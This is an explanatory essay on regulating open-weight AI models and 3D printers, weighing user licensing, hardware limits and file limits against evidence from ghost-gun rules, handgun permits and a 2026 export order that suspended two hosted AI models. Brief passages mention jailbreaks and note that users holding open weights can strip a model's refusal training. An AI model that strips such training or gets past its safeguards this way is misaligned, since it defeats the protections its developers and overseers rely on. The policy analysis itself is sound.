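# Licences and restrictions on open AI models and 3D printing: whether they work and what they cost

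## What is being restricted, and the three ways to do it

Open AI models and 3D printers are both generative technologies, meaning general-purpose tools that turn data or instructions into new content or objects that their makers did not foresee. An open AI model is a file that anyone may download and run. Its user can have it write a program, translate a letter or, if the model is capable enough, search somebody else's computer system for weaknesses. A 3D printer builds solid objects from a digital design, and the same machine can make a cupboard handle or the frame of a pistol. States have usually monitored dangerous goods at factories, borders and dealers, but a person who makes such goods at home from a file passes through none of these.

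Governments have tried or proposed three kinds of control: licensing users, limiting the hardware, and limiting the sharing of files. Supporters think these rules close an easy route to serious harm. Critics answer that determined people find another route, while everyone else loses some freedom to make things and to work unobserved.

### What makes a technology generative

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain named the idea generativity in *The Generative Internet* (2006), defining it as a technology's "capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". He was writing about personal computers connected to the internet, and he feared that security scares would push buyers and regulators towards locked-down devices that run only what the manufacturer allows.

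Zittrain made generativity depend on four qualities. Leverage is how much effort a tool saves, and on what range of jobs. Adaptability is how easily people can turn the tool to new purposes. Paper, which can be used for writing or for wrapping fish, is more adaptable than a ploughshare, which is good for little besides planting. Ease of mastery is how easily people can learn to use the tool. Paper, which small children can use, is easier to master than an aeroplane. Accessibility is how readily people can get the tool and the knowledge needed to control it, and Zittrain listed price, secrecy, taxes and regulation among the things that reduce it.

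AI models do well on the first three because they take instructions in everyday language and can handle a wide range of tasks. Printers are harder to master but very adaptable. Each control discussed here deliberately lowers one of the four. A licence makes a tool less accessible, and rejecting certain designs makes a printer less adaptable.

*Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (Internet Governance Project, 2008) objected that the definition of generativity is too vague to guide policy, and that generativity results more from politics, economics and history than from engineers' design. This counts against treating generativity as a quantity for the law to maximise, because nobody can measure how much of it a given lock destroys. The objection is weaker against using the word as a description. If politics and economics decide how open a tool is, then regulation can change that, as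 advocates of restriction suppose.

### Two files and two machines

Anyone can download and copy gpt-oss-20B, an AI model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, it can run offline on a suitably equipped Apple computer. When it runs offline, no company sees the questions or the answers. Similarly, someone with a 3D printer can download a blueprint, a digital design file, and make an object from it without a sale that anyone could record. Software cuts the design into thin layers, and the printer lays them down one on top of another, usually in melted plastic.

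3D printing and AI both need a file and a machine. A printer can make almost anything that fits inside it, but each blueprint yields only one object, so a rule against one gun blueprint leaves the printer's other uses alone. In AI, the file is the general-purpose part, because the model supplies the ability to write, program and plan while the computer supplies only arithmetic. A rule against a model therefore removes its good uses along with the bad. Among rules on hardware, the one on printers reaches further than its target, because owners make everything else on the same machine.

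People who can download a model may not be able to run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leung's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* describes it as the largest model that anyone could download at the time. Few people can run K3 at home because it needs data-centre hardware. The popular program Ollama, which normally runs models on the user's own computer, offered K3 only from Ollama's servers. Smaller models can run on home computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to score well on tests, so the delay in practice may be somewhat longer.

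### Open-weight and hosted models

An AI model's file holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or by sending requests from their own programs.

These are two regions on a longer scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out seven levels of access in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The levels range from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may take and use without restriction. Most "open" models are not fully open, because their developers publish the weights but not the data or the training code. Specialists therefore prefer "open-weight"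 to "open source". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that each component of an AI system, from the computing power to the records of how it runs, can be more or less open, so a law about "open AI" may miss what its drafters care about. The weights matter most for misuse, because a person needs them to run the model and change its behaviour.

The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, refuse requests, update it for everyone at once, and withdraw it. Nobody can do these things with a model that strangers have downloaded. Anthropic did most of them with its model Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards against misuse for hacking, which were strict enough that many users complained, and a rule that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past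 the safeguards. The statement also announced that Anthropic was cutting off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every customer because of a government order it had received that afternoon.

A provider's control over a hosted model is imperfect. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", techniques for getting past its safeguards, and a provider loses exclusive control of its model if someone steals the weights. But a provider that discovers a weakness in its safeguards can fix it. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove this training far more easily when they have the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

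Both sides of this debate agree on that point. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many smaller firms concede that developers cannot control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied the same month that released weights cannot be withdrawn and are very difficult to guard or monitor. The two sides disagree about who gains. The signers argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny uncovers flaws. Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on all open models, but he thinks it at least as likely that wide access to strong ones would help attackers more than defenders, above all in biology.

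The disagreement matters more because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put this lag at an average of four months since January 2026.

### Open is not the same as decentralised

A technology is open, in the sense used here, if anyone may copy the file, and decentralised if no single party runs the system. People often treat the two as the same. Kimi K3 is open, but most of its users will run it on a few companies' servers, and those companies can monitor use and refuse requests as any other host can. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes this as a strategy in which Chinese firms give away the weights and sell the services around them, so that users still end up dependent on the firms. A technology can also be closed but decentralised. Zittrain pointed out that outsiders could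 not rewrite Microsoft's Windows, but millions of owners ran it on their own machines and added any programs they liked.

Distribution can be centralised even where use is not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the central website where developers publish open models, with more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. A single company therefore handles a large share of the copying, although it cannot control what happens to a copy afterwards.

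This second property often matters more to a regulator. A rule needs a control point, meaning a person or company that users must go through and that the state can enforce the rule on, such as a shop, a website or a cloud provider. An open technology may have several control points, but a fully decentralised one has hardly any. Zittrain wrote about "points of control" in 2006 and warned that authoritarian governments could use any that other countries built into the personal computer.

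### Licensing users, limiting hardware, limiting files

User licensing requires a person to get official permission, or pass a check, before getting or using the technology. The driving licence is a familiar example. Zittrain observed that the state can revoke it, and that the nature of cars keeps the cost of enforcing the revocation reasonable. A model running on a home computer has no equivalent of a car's size, number plate or presence on public roads.

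Licensing can work through a host, however, and the order that shut down Fable 5 was a rule of this type. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from everyone else at short notice, so it cut off all its customers. The department exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 rule on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The episode is good evidence that a host can enforce a restriction within hours, but it failed to separate permitted users from forbidden ones, at least at that speed. No company has comparable control over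 the use of an open-weight model. The nearest equivalent is the website that provides the download or, for a printer, the shop that sells it, and neither has contact with the user afterwards.

Limits on hardware restrict the machine rather than the user, by controlling who may buy it or what it will do. Examples include New York's law on 3D printers that refuse to print gun parts and American limits on exporting advanced AI chips. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), extended the chip limits to remote use, because customers abroad could rent time on restricted chips in a third country's data centre without importing any. Chipmakers, data-centre operators and printer manufacturers are good places to enforce these limits because they are few, easy to find and need to stay in business. They have less control over machines that people already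 own. A general-purpose computer, as Zittrain stressed, runs whatever code its owner loads. If a rule depends on software inside the machine, owners may be able to get around it by changing that software.

Limits on files restrict publishing or sharing the weights or the blueprint. In 2000, an American court barred a developer from publishing a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. Nobel and colleagues cite that case, along with government attempts to restrict strong encryption, to show that earlier limits on code targeted narrow functions, whereas some current proposals would ban open release of the most advanced AI models altogether. China may be moving in the same direction. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 its commerce ministry unveiled a plan to ban the export of AI tools able to attack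 critical infrastructure, and that Alibaba then launched its newest Qwen model without releasing the weights. The plan may not be the whole explanation, since a company can also have commercial reasons to withhold its best model.

Before a file is released, a rule that binds its developer controls everyone's access to it. After release, the state has to regulate the websites that offer the file and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that this is enough, because a ban can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and states outlaw many things that a few offenders still manage to get. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They think removing a file from the main sites significantly hinders casual wrongdoers, but motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted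 elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Whether a model can still be restricted after its weights are public probably depends largely on its size. A model as big as Kimi K3 is of little use without a data centre, so cloud companies can still control who uses it long after its release. People can run a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, or print a gun from a blueprint, without a cloud company.

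### Laws on conduct and duties on developers

The three controls differ from laws that punish harmful conduct. A law against breaking into computers or shooting people applies whatever tool the offender used. It needs no control point, because the police and courts act on the offender, normally after the harm or the attempt. The weakness of such laws is that punishment comes too late to be much use for some harms. Advocates of restriction start from this point, and their usual example is a pandemic.

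They also differ from duties on developers, which require a company to test a model, document it or report on it without determining who may have it. The European Union's AI Act works mainly through such duties. Its accompanying voluntary code of practice advises developers of general-purpose models to take safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises this stage for open models because monitoring them later is so hard. Amodei's proposal of compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, is also such a duty, at least until a model fails.

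A duty on developers can in practice limit which files they release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the most advanced models responsible for safety after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that no open-weight developer could have complied, since nobody can patch or supervise copies on other people's computers.

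## When a restriction counts as working: the record on ghost guns

A ghost gun is a privately made firearm without a serial number, built from a kit or printed parts. Licensed American gun dealers must check a buyer's record before a sale, and police can use the serial number to trace a recovered gun to its first buyer. For years neither safeguard applied to ghost guns, because kit sellers argued that an unfinished gun did not count as a gun. In 2022 the federal government and several states applied the ordinary rules to the kits. Police, state agencies and researchers have since gathered more evidence about the effects of this change than exists for most controls on things people make at home.

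### Three questions and a formula

A restriction can work in the sense that people obey it, that it reduces the misuse it targets, or that it reduces total harm. It can do one of these without doing the next. For example, if every kit seller obeyed the law and every would-be buyer stole a pistol instead, ghost-gun crime would fall to zero but total harm would be no lower.

Displacement is the switch by people whom a rule blocks to another route to the same result. Its effect is easy to write down:

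harm prevented = H × c × (1 − d)

Here H is the yearly harm done through the restricted route, c is the share of would-be misusers whom the rule keeps off that route, and d is the share of those blocked people who do the same harm another way. Suppose people commit 100 shootings a year with ghost guns, the rule keeps 60% of the would-be shooters from getting one (c = 0.6), and half of those find another gun (d = 0.5). The rule then prevents 100 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 30 shootings. It would prevent 60 if d were 0, 45 if d were 0.25, and 6 if d were 0.9. If everyone it blocks finds another gun (d = 1), the rule prevents no shootings, however well people obey it.

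Two people can therefore agree on H and c and still disagree about the rule because they assume different values of d. Of the three, d is the hardest to measure, because police who recover a stolen pistol do not learn whether its owner would have preferred a kit.

### The futility argument

Opponents of restrictions often argue that determined people cause most of the harm and will get the weapon anyway, so the rule burdens only the law-abiding. People now make the same argument about open-weight AI models.

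In terms of the formula, the futility argument assumes that c is low or d is high for determined people, and that they account for most of H. Even if both are true, it does not follow that the rule is futile. Suppose again that there are 100 incidents, 80 caused by determined people and 20 by everybody else. If the rule blocks 30% of the determined people and 80% of those blocked find another route, it prevents about 5 incidents in that group. If it blocks 90% of the others and 20% of those blocked find another route, it prevents about 14 more. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule can mostly fail against the people who do most of the harm and still prevent about a fifth of the total. Showing that a rule is futile therefore requires data on how large these quantities are.

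### The rule on kits, and whether sellers obeyed it

American law treats the frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle as the gun itself. Companies sold kits with that part almost finished, along with the tools and instructions to complete it. The Trace, a non-profit news site that covers gun violence, reported in 2024 that buyers could put many of the kits together in under 30 minutes.

In April 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal gun regulator, issued a rule that legally classed such kits and part-finished frames as firearms if a buyer could "readily" complete them. From August 2022 makers had to hold a licence and stamp serial numbers on the parts, and sellers had to run background checks. Anyone who could lawfully own a gun could still buy a kit. California went further with its own law, most of which took effect in June 2022. By 2023 the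 state generally prohibited possession of guns without serial numbers.

Sellers were a good target for restrictions. Polymer80 made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at American crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. It had effectively closed by 2024, after lawsuits and the loss of most of its market, according to The Trace. Three more companies agreed to stop selling parts without serial numbers in California and to pay a total of $675,000, according to Giffords, a gun control campaign group that helped bring the case.

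Rules aimed at makers did much worse. Since July 2018 California has required anyone who builds a gun at home to apply for a serial number and engrave it. Police in the state recovered 695 ghost guns in 2018 and 10,969 in 2021. The comparison is rough because the kit industry was growing fast, but the requirement depended on builders coming forward, and it did not prevent the increase.

### What police recovered

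The national figures are the least reliable. The ATF's total for ghost guns recovered from 2017 to 2023 is 92,702, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule*, published on The Smoking Gun, a site run by the gun-control group Everytown. Recoveries reported to the agency rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, according to *Tracking the Untraceable* (Newman, 2025), a student paper supervised at Duke University. Everytown's *Ghost Guns* puts the 2022 count above 25,000 and the increase in 2023 at less than 1%.

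These figures count guns that police chose to send to the ATF for tracing. Everytown quotes the agency's warning that the rise reflects "both increased criminal use of these firearms and enhanced awareness among law enforcement". The ATF had been training officers to recognise ghost guns and submit them. It is therefore unclear how much of the tenfold rise comes from more criminal use. The flat figure for 2023 is just as ambiguous, since better reporting could hide a fall.

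California's figures are better because state law requires police to report every crime gun they recover. The table gives the counts from the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026).

| Year | Ghost guns | Guns with defaced serial numbers | Guns with serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 695 | 1,062 | 43,141 |
| 2019 | 1,593 | 1,055 | 42,822 |
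| 2020 | 5,579 | 1,420 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 10,969 | 1,508 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 10,194 | 1,323 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 8,471 | 1,209 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | 8,345 | 1,078 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | 6,940 | 1,021 | 46,288 |

Police recovered 37% fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021, but only 2% fewer guns with serial numbers. This is the best evidence that the rules cut the misuse they targeted, because a general drop in crime or policing should have reduced both. The fall was uneven, with almost no change in 2024, and police still recovered more than four times as many ghost guns in 2025 as in 2019. A rule that cuts new supply but leaves existing guns in circulation would be likely to produce this pattern.

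California counts any illegally possessed gun as a "crime gun", so the figures do not measure shootings. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, suspected that part of the rise to 2021 came from police enforcing the duty to register homemade guns. The later fall is stronger evidence, because seizures dropped even though California had given police more reasons to seize unserialised guns by outlawing their possession. The fall may still be overstated, since police forces report some guns late, which could raise the 2025 figure, and officers can mistake a ghost gun with a fake serial number for a factory-made one.

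The state's justice department also reads too much into its own numbers. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026) suggests that police might have recovered tens of thousands more ghost guns from 2023 to 2025 if the earlier trend had continued. But recoveries had been doubling or tripling in most years, and no market grows that fast for long. Extending that trend therefore exaggerates the effect of the rules, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

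Outside California, The Trace asked police in a dozen cities for their ghost gun counts, and several had none. New York's count fell from 436 in 2022 to 400 in 2023, and Philadelphia's from 575 to 526. A group of 20 large cities that urged the Supreme Court to uphold the ATF rule reported similar drops, from 500 to 407 in Washington, 104 to 86 in Boston, and 54 to 21 in Pittsburgh. All these counts fell, but the numbers are small, most come without a count of ordinary guns for comparison, and the cities either had an interest in the outcome or happened to keep records.

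### Did buyers switch to other guns, or to printers?

If large numbers of people blocked by the kit rules had turned to stolen or trafficked guns, recoveries of guns with serial numbers should have risen, but they fell slightly. Recoveries of guns with defaced serial numbers, the obvious substitute for someone who wants an untraceable weapon, fell by about a third, back to their 2019 level. This is evidence against heavy displacement in California, but not proof, because gun violence was falling across the state at the same time and recoveries of ordinary guns might have fallen further without displacement.

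Criminals have other ways to get guns. In the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* (2026), Richard Marianos, a former senior ATF official, said their main sources were still theft and "straw" purchases, in which one person buys a gun for someone who is barred from buying it. *Firearm Violence Following the Implementation of California’s Gun Violence Restraining Order Law*, a peer-reviewed study from 2022, notes that most prisoners who had a gun at the time of their offence got it from the underground market, theft or a friend.

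Supporters of the futility argument can cite both, but underground sellers need a supply of guns. David Pucino, a lawyer at Giffords, told The Trace that traffickers were a significant part of the kit makers' business. If so, the kit rules also affect people who never dealt with a kit seller. Mark Kraft, a retired ATF agent, made the related point that burglars can only steal guns that are there to steal.

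Printing is a more worrying substitute, because a printed gun needs no kit seller. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention reports that the industry is moving quickly towards products for making guns on printers and computer-controlled milling machines. Everytown reports that some kit sellers switched to offering printing files after the ATF rule. Kraft thought the rule had clearly affected a couple of categories of ghost gun, but not all.

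So far, the switch to printed guns looks smaller than the decline in kit guns. California's ghost-gun count includes both kinds without separating them, but the total would not have fallen by 37% if printed guns had fully replaced kit guns. Former ATF officials differ on the threat. Marianos thought that plastic parts were becoming more viable. Carlos Canino, who ran the agency's Los Angeles division, told the Washington Examiner that fully printed guns "are not a thing" and that he rarely came across them. His remark does not cover the many homemade guns that combine a printed frame with ordinary metal parts.

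California has responded with a recent law that will require background checks and sale records for gun barrels, which people commonly buy to finish a printed gun. Some states have also turned to limits on blueprints and to printers that block the printing of gun parts.

### Homicides and suicides

A drop in ghost guns does not necessarily reduce deaths. Newman's paper is the most direct attempt to find out whether it does. She used death records from 2013 to 2023 from nine states that had passed laws requiring serial numbers or background checks for gun parts. Her regression compared homicide rates before and after each law, controlling for lasting differences between the states and for yearly changes common to all of them.

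After a law took effect, annual gun homicides fell by 1.28 per 100,000 people, or 29.9%. Homicides by other means rose by 0.22, offsetting roughly a sixth of the apparent gain, which is a crude estimate of d. Total homicides fell by 1.07 per 100,000, or 18.3%, though the margin of error just includes zero.

An effect that large is hard to believe. A rule on ghost guns cannot prevent more killings than people commit with ghost guns, and even at their peak in California these made up about 18% of crime guns. Newman also doubts the size and finds the cautious end of her range, a fall of about 0.15 per 100,000 or roughly 3.5%, more credible. The study is also limited because every state in the panel passed a law, which leaves no comparison with states that never did. In five of the nine states, the law took effect in 2022, so there was only one full year of results. Nine states are also few for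 this method, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the reported range.

Newman also looked at California alone and found little sign that the spread of kits had raised the homicide rate. Between 2017 and 2019, as ghost guns became more common, the state's gun homicide rate fell relative to the national one, then rose only slightly by 2021.

California's Office of Gun Violence Prevention gives a more optimistic account. It reports that the state's gun homicide rate fell by 35% in the three years to 2024, while rates of homicide and suicide by other means stayed roughly stable. These figures suggest that few people switched to other methods, but they do not show that the kit rules caused the fall. Homicide was falling across the country, and the office itself gives perhaps the greatest credit to programmes that work directly with people at high risk of being shot.

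*Ghost Gun Recovery and Firearm Deaths in California, 2014-2023*, by researchers at New York University and elsewhere, compared the number of ghost guns that police recovered in each California county with death records, adjusting for how urban and how segregated the county was. For every 20 ghost guns recovered per 100,000 people, the gun suicide rate was 6.4% higher the following year, according to the NYU School of Global Public Health. The researchers found no significant link with gun homicides or with gun deaths overall. The suicide link held for men, white people and Hispanic people, but not for women or for Black or Asian people, according to Gothamist's *Ghost guns tied to higher suicide rates but not homicides* (2026).

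This is a correlation in one state, and Diana Silver, one of the researchers, told MindSite News in *Ghost Guns, Made at Home on 3-D Printers* (2026) that the team could not generalise beyond California. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms objects in *Study Claims 'Ghost Guns' Not Linked to Increase Homicides* (2026) that the researchers do not seem to have checked total suicides, so the guns may have changed the method but not the number of deaths. The objection is fair and raises the question of d again. California's rate of suicide by other means was stable, which is some evidence against the objection, but a statewide average cannot show what happened in each county.

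Across these studies, the effect on homicide is uncertain and probably modest. The studies give some reason to think the effect on suicide matters more than one would expect from the public debate, which is mostly about crime.

### Who causes the harm, and who bears the burden

The premise that determined criminals cause most of the harm looks weaker if suicides are a large part of it, and the evidence on age also counts against it. In Baltimore, Newman reports, 41% of people arrested with ghost guns between January 2023 and April 2024 were under 21 or were arrested in a case involving someone under 21. Federal law stops licensed dealers from selling handguns to people under 21. Some of them would have found another gun, but a kit that is quick to assemble and sold without an age check suits casual buyers at least as well as committed ones. The Baltimore figure comes from an expert report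 written to support the city's lawsuit against Polymer80.

Little is known about how much violence ghost guns cause. Police recovered 45,240 suspected ghost guns from 2016 to 2021, and federal records tie at least 692 of them, about 1.5%, to a homicide or attempted homicide, according to the Washington Examiner. Marianos complained that police forces publish totals without saying how people used the guns or whether anyone faced prosecution, and *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) also reports that very little is known about the crimes involved. If ghost guns cause little violence, that would limit what even a perfectly enforced rule on kits could achieve.

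The claim that the restrictions burden only law-abiding people is partly right. Hobbyists who had broken no law lost suppliers, and those who still buy kits must pass a background check and leave a record. Pucino argues that most customers were not hobbyists, because people who enjoyed finishing a gun could have kept buying kits with serial numbers, but sales collapsed. This does not fully follow, since some lawful buyers object to the record itself, and lawsuits helped to close the largest maker. Still, a collapse on that scale is hard to explain unless avoiding the check was a large part of the appeal.

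### The rule in court

Judges have now considered the burden on lawful makers. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, on 26 March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the ATF rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Gun Control Act of 1968 lets the agency regulate at least some kits and unfinished frames. He compared a nearly complete frame to a flat-pack table, which its owner calls a table before assembling it. The case concerned only whether the ATF had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* points out that Gorsuch left other questions open.

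On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, decided two of these questions against the government. He held that the rule violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, because Americans had made their own guns without restriction since the founding. A 2022 Supreme Court decision requires modern gun laws that cover protected conduct to have a historical counterpart. O'Connor also found the rule too vague, objecting that it left the ATF to decide when "a hunk of metal or plastic" became a firearm (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*).

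The ruling protects the plaintiffs but did not end the rule for everyone. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that it covers only some products of Defense Distributed, the company that sued. But TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that it covers future as well as current members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The exemption may therefore grow as people join the foundation, and c would shrink as it did. The government could appeal, and Giffords and Everytown's legal arm have called on it to do so.

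State laws face the same challenge. In September 2026 Judge Maryellen Noreika held that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames and receivers violated the Second Amendment, and the state asked her to reconsider, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*. Delaware argues that requiring a serial number burdens the right slightly at most. But in 2022, Newman notes, a federal judge in California ruled that the text of the amendment does not cover making one's own gun.

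## Licensing the people who use the technology

The rules on ghost-gun kits made sellers check each buyer. User licensing extends such checks to people who use the technology itself. It is separate from the copyright licences that come with many open-weight models, which set conditions of use through a private contract.

A licensing system has to identify applicants, check them against some standard, grant or refuse permission, and detect unlicensed use. If nobody can detect unlicensed use, people who are refused a licence can use the technology anyway, and people who would qualify have little reason to apply.

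| Technology | Who checks the user | Who can refuse | How unlicensed use comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Licensing authority | Licensing authority | Police stop drivers on public roads |
| Handgun, in a state that requires permits | Police | Police, and any seller who sees no permit | Police trace recovered guns |
| 3D printer, under New York's proposal | State agency, at the shop's request | Shop | No routine way |
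| Hosted AI model | Provider | Provider | Provider's records of use |
| Open-weight model on a home computer | Nobody | Nobody | No routine way |

All four steps fail for a model that runs at home. A download site could demand proof of identity, but one approved user can pass the file to any number of others, and every copy works as well as the original. Detecting those copies would mean searching homes or monitoring private computers. Supporters of licensing can reply that even a seldom-enforced permit rule lets police charge someone found with an unlicensed tool before that person has hurt anybody, but this helps only when the police already have a reason to look.

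### Handgun permits

The best case for user licensing comes from American states that require a permit to buy a handgun. Federal law requires licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to run background checks. Under a permit-to-purchase law, both may sell only to someone with a permit. Buyers apply to the police for the permit, often in person and with fingerprints, which means that straw buyers have to deal with the police too.

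In 2007 Missouri repealed its law requiring a permit to buy a handgun. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) compared the state's death rates before and after the repeal with those elsewhere. It estimated that gun homicides rose by 23% up to 2010, or 55 to 63 extra deaths a year, while homicides by other means did not change.

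Connecticut did the reverse and introduced a permit law in 1995. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) compared the state with a weighted mix of others that matched its earlier homicide rates, and estimated that the law cut gun homicides by 40% over ten years. They found no similar fall in other homicides. McCourt and colleagues (2020) followed both states until 2017 and estimated that gun homicides fell by 28% in Connecticut and rose by 47% in Missouri. Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks but did not then require permits, showed no comparable benefit. This suggests that applying to the police matters, not only the database check.

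These large effects come from very few states, and the estimates vary considerably with the years covered. Missouri also loosened its law on lethal self-defence in 2007, which makes the effect of the repeal harder to isolate. Still, gun deaths fell after one state adopted a permit and rose after another dropped one, and killers do not seem to have switched to other weapons in large numbers. This evidence is better than the evidence for any other kind of user licensing discussed here.

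Handguns have features that help licensing work. Factories make most of them and stamp each with a serial number. A seller who ignores the permit rule risks prosecution if police trace the gun, and a buyer who passes a gun on no longer has it. 3D printers have some of these features, and AI models have hardly any.

### New York's bill to check printer buyers

*Assembly Bill A2228* (New York State Senate, 2025), which Assembly member Jenifer Rajkumar introduced in January 2025, would extend the background check for gun buyers to people buying some 3D printers. Any retailer selling a printer that can make a firearm, or any part of one, would have to request the buyer's criminal history from the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services. The division could send the buyer's fingerprints to the FBI for a national check. It would have 15 business days to decide whether the buyer had a conviction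 or an outstanding warrant that would rule out a gun licence, and would then notify the retailer.

In practice, the bill would cover schools, small firms and hobbyists as well as gun-makers, because nearly any printer can make some component of a firearm. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the proposal defines a 3D printer as a computer-driven device that can produce a three-dimensional object from a digital model. Read literally, that definition could include the computer-controlled milling machines in ordinary workshops.

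Rajkumar argued that printers let people make untraceable guns without a background check. Gizmodo's *New York Proposes Doing Background Checks on Anyone Buying a 3D Printer* quotes her memo for an earlier version of the bill, in which she wrote that New York City had taken 100 printed guns off the streets in 2019 and 637 in 2022. The 2022 figure is hard to accept as a count of printed guns, because the city's police reported 436 ghost guns of every kind to The Trace for that year. Seizures did rise, but most of the increase probably came from guns built from kits.

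A2228 places a duty on retailers at the moment of sale. It would not reach printers that people already own or apply to people who sell used ones privately, and it would be hard to enforce against foreign manufacturers that ship directly to customers. Commenters on the legislature's website pointed out most of these gaps, and one who described himself as a felon added that his wife could buy a printer for him. Others noted that anyone can build a printer from published designs and ordinary parts. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) made the same objection to a separate New York law on printers that block gun files.

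Despite these gaps, the check could prevent some harm, as the kit rules apparently did, if many people with criminal records want printed guns on impulse. They would face a three-week wait and a likely refusal at the shop. But kit sellers supplied a product with one purpose, so checking their customers affected few other people. A check on printer buyers would mostly affect people who will never print a gun part, and it would miss first offenders, who have no record. The same commenter wrote that, because of a drug offence 15 years earlier, the bill would stop him from buying a printer for his son, who was interested in robotics.

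The legislature has not passed the bill. The earlier version died in committee, and the new one was last referred to the Assembly's Codes committee in January 2026, with no votes, according to FastDemocracy's *A 2228* (2025). New York regulated the machines instead of their buyers. It was the first state to enact a law requiring printers to block gun files, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

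### The order barring foreigners from two AI models

A hosted model should be much easier to license, because every user gets access through the provider. The American order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, tested this at very large scale. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export. A law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a specific advanced AI model.

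The system failed to identify people reliably because the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address gives a rough location, and a payment card may show a country, but neither establishes citizenship. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies also build models into their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, so the provider may know which company sent a request but not which employee. To comply, a company using the model would have had to work out which of its staff could reach it by any of these routes.

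American customers lost access even though the order allowed them to have it. So did foreign staff at American companies and foreign specialists who defend computer systems against attack. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later.

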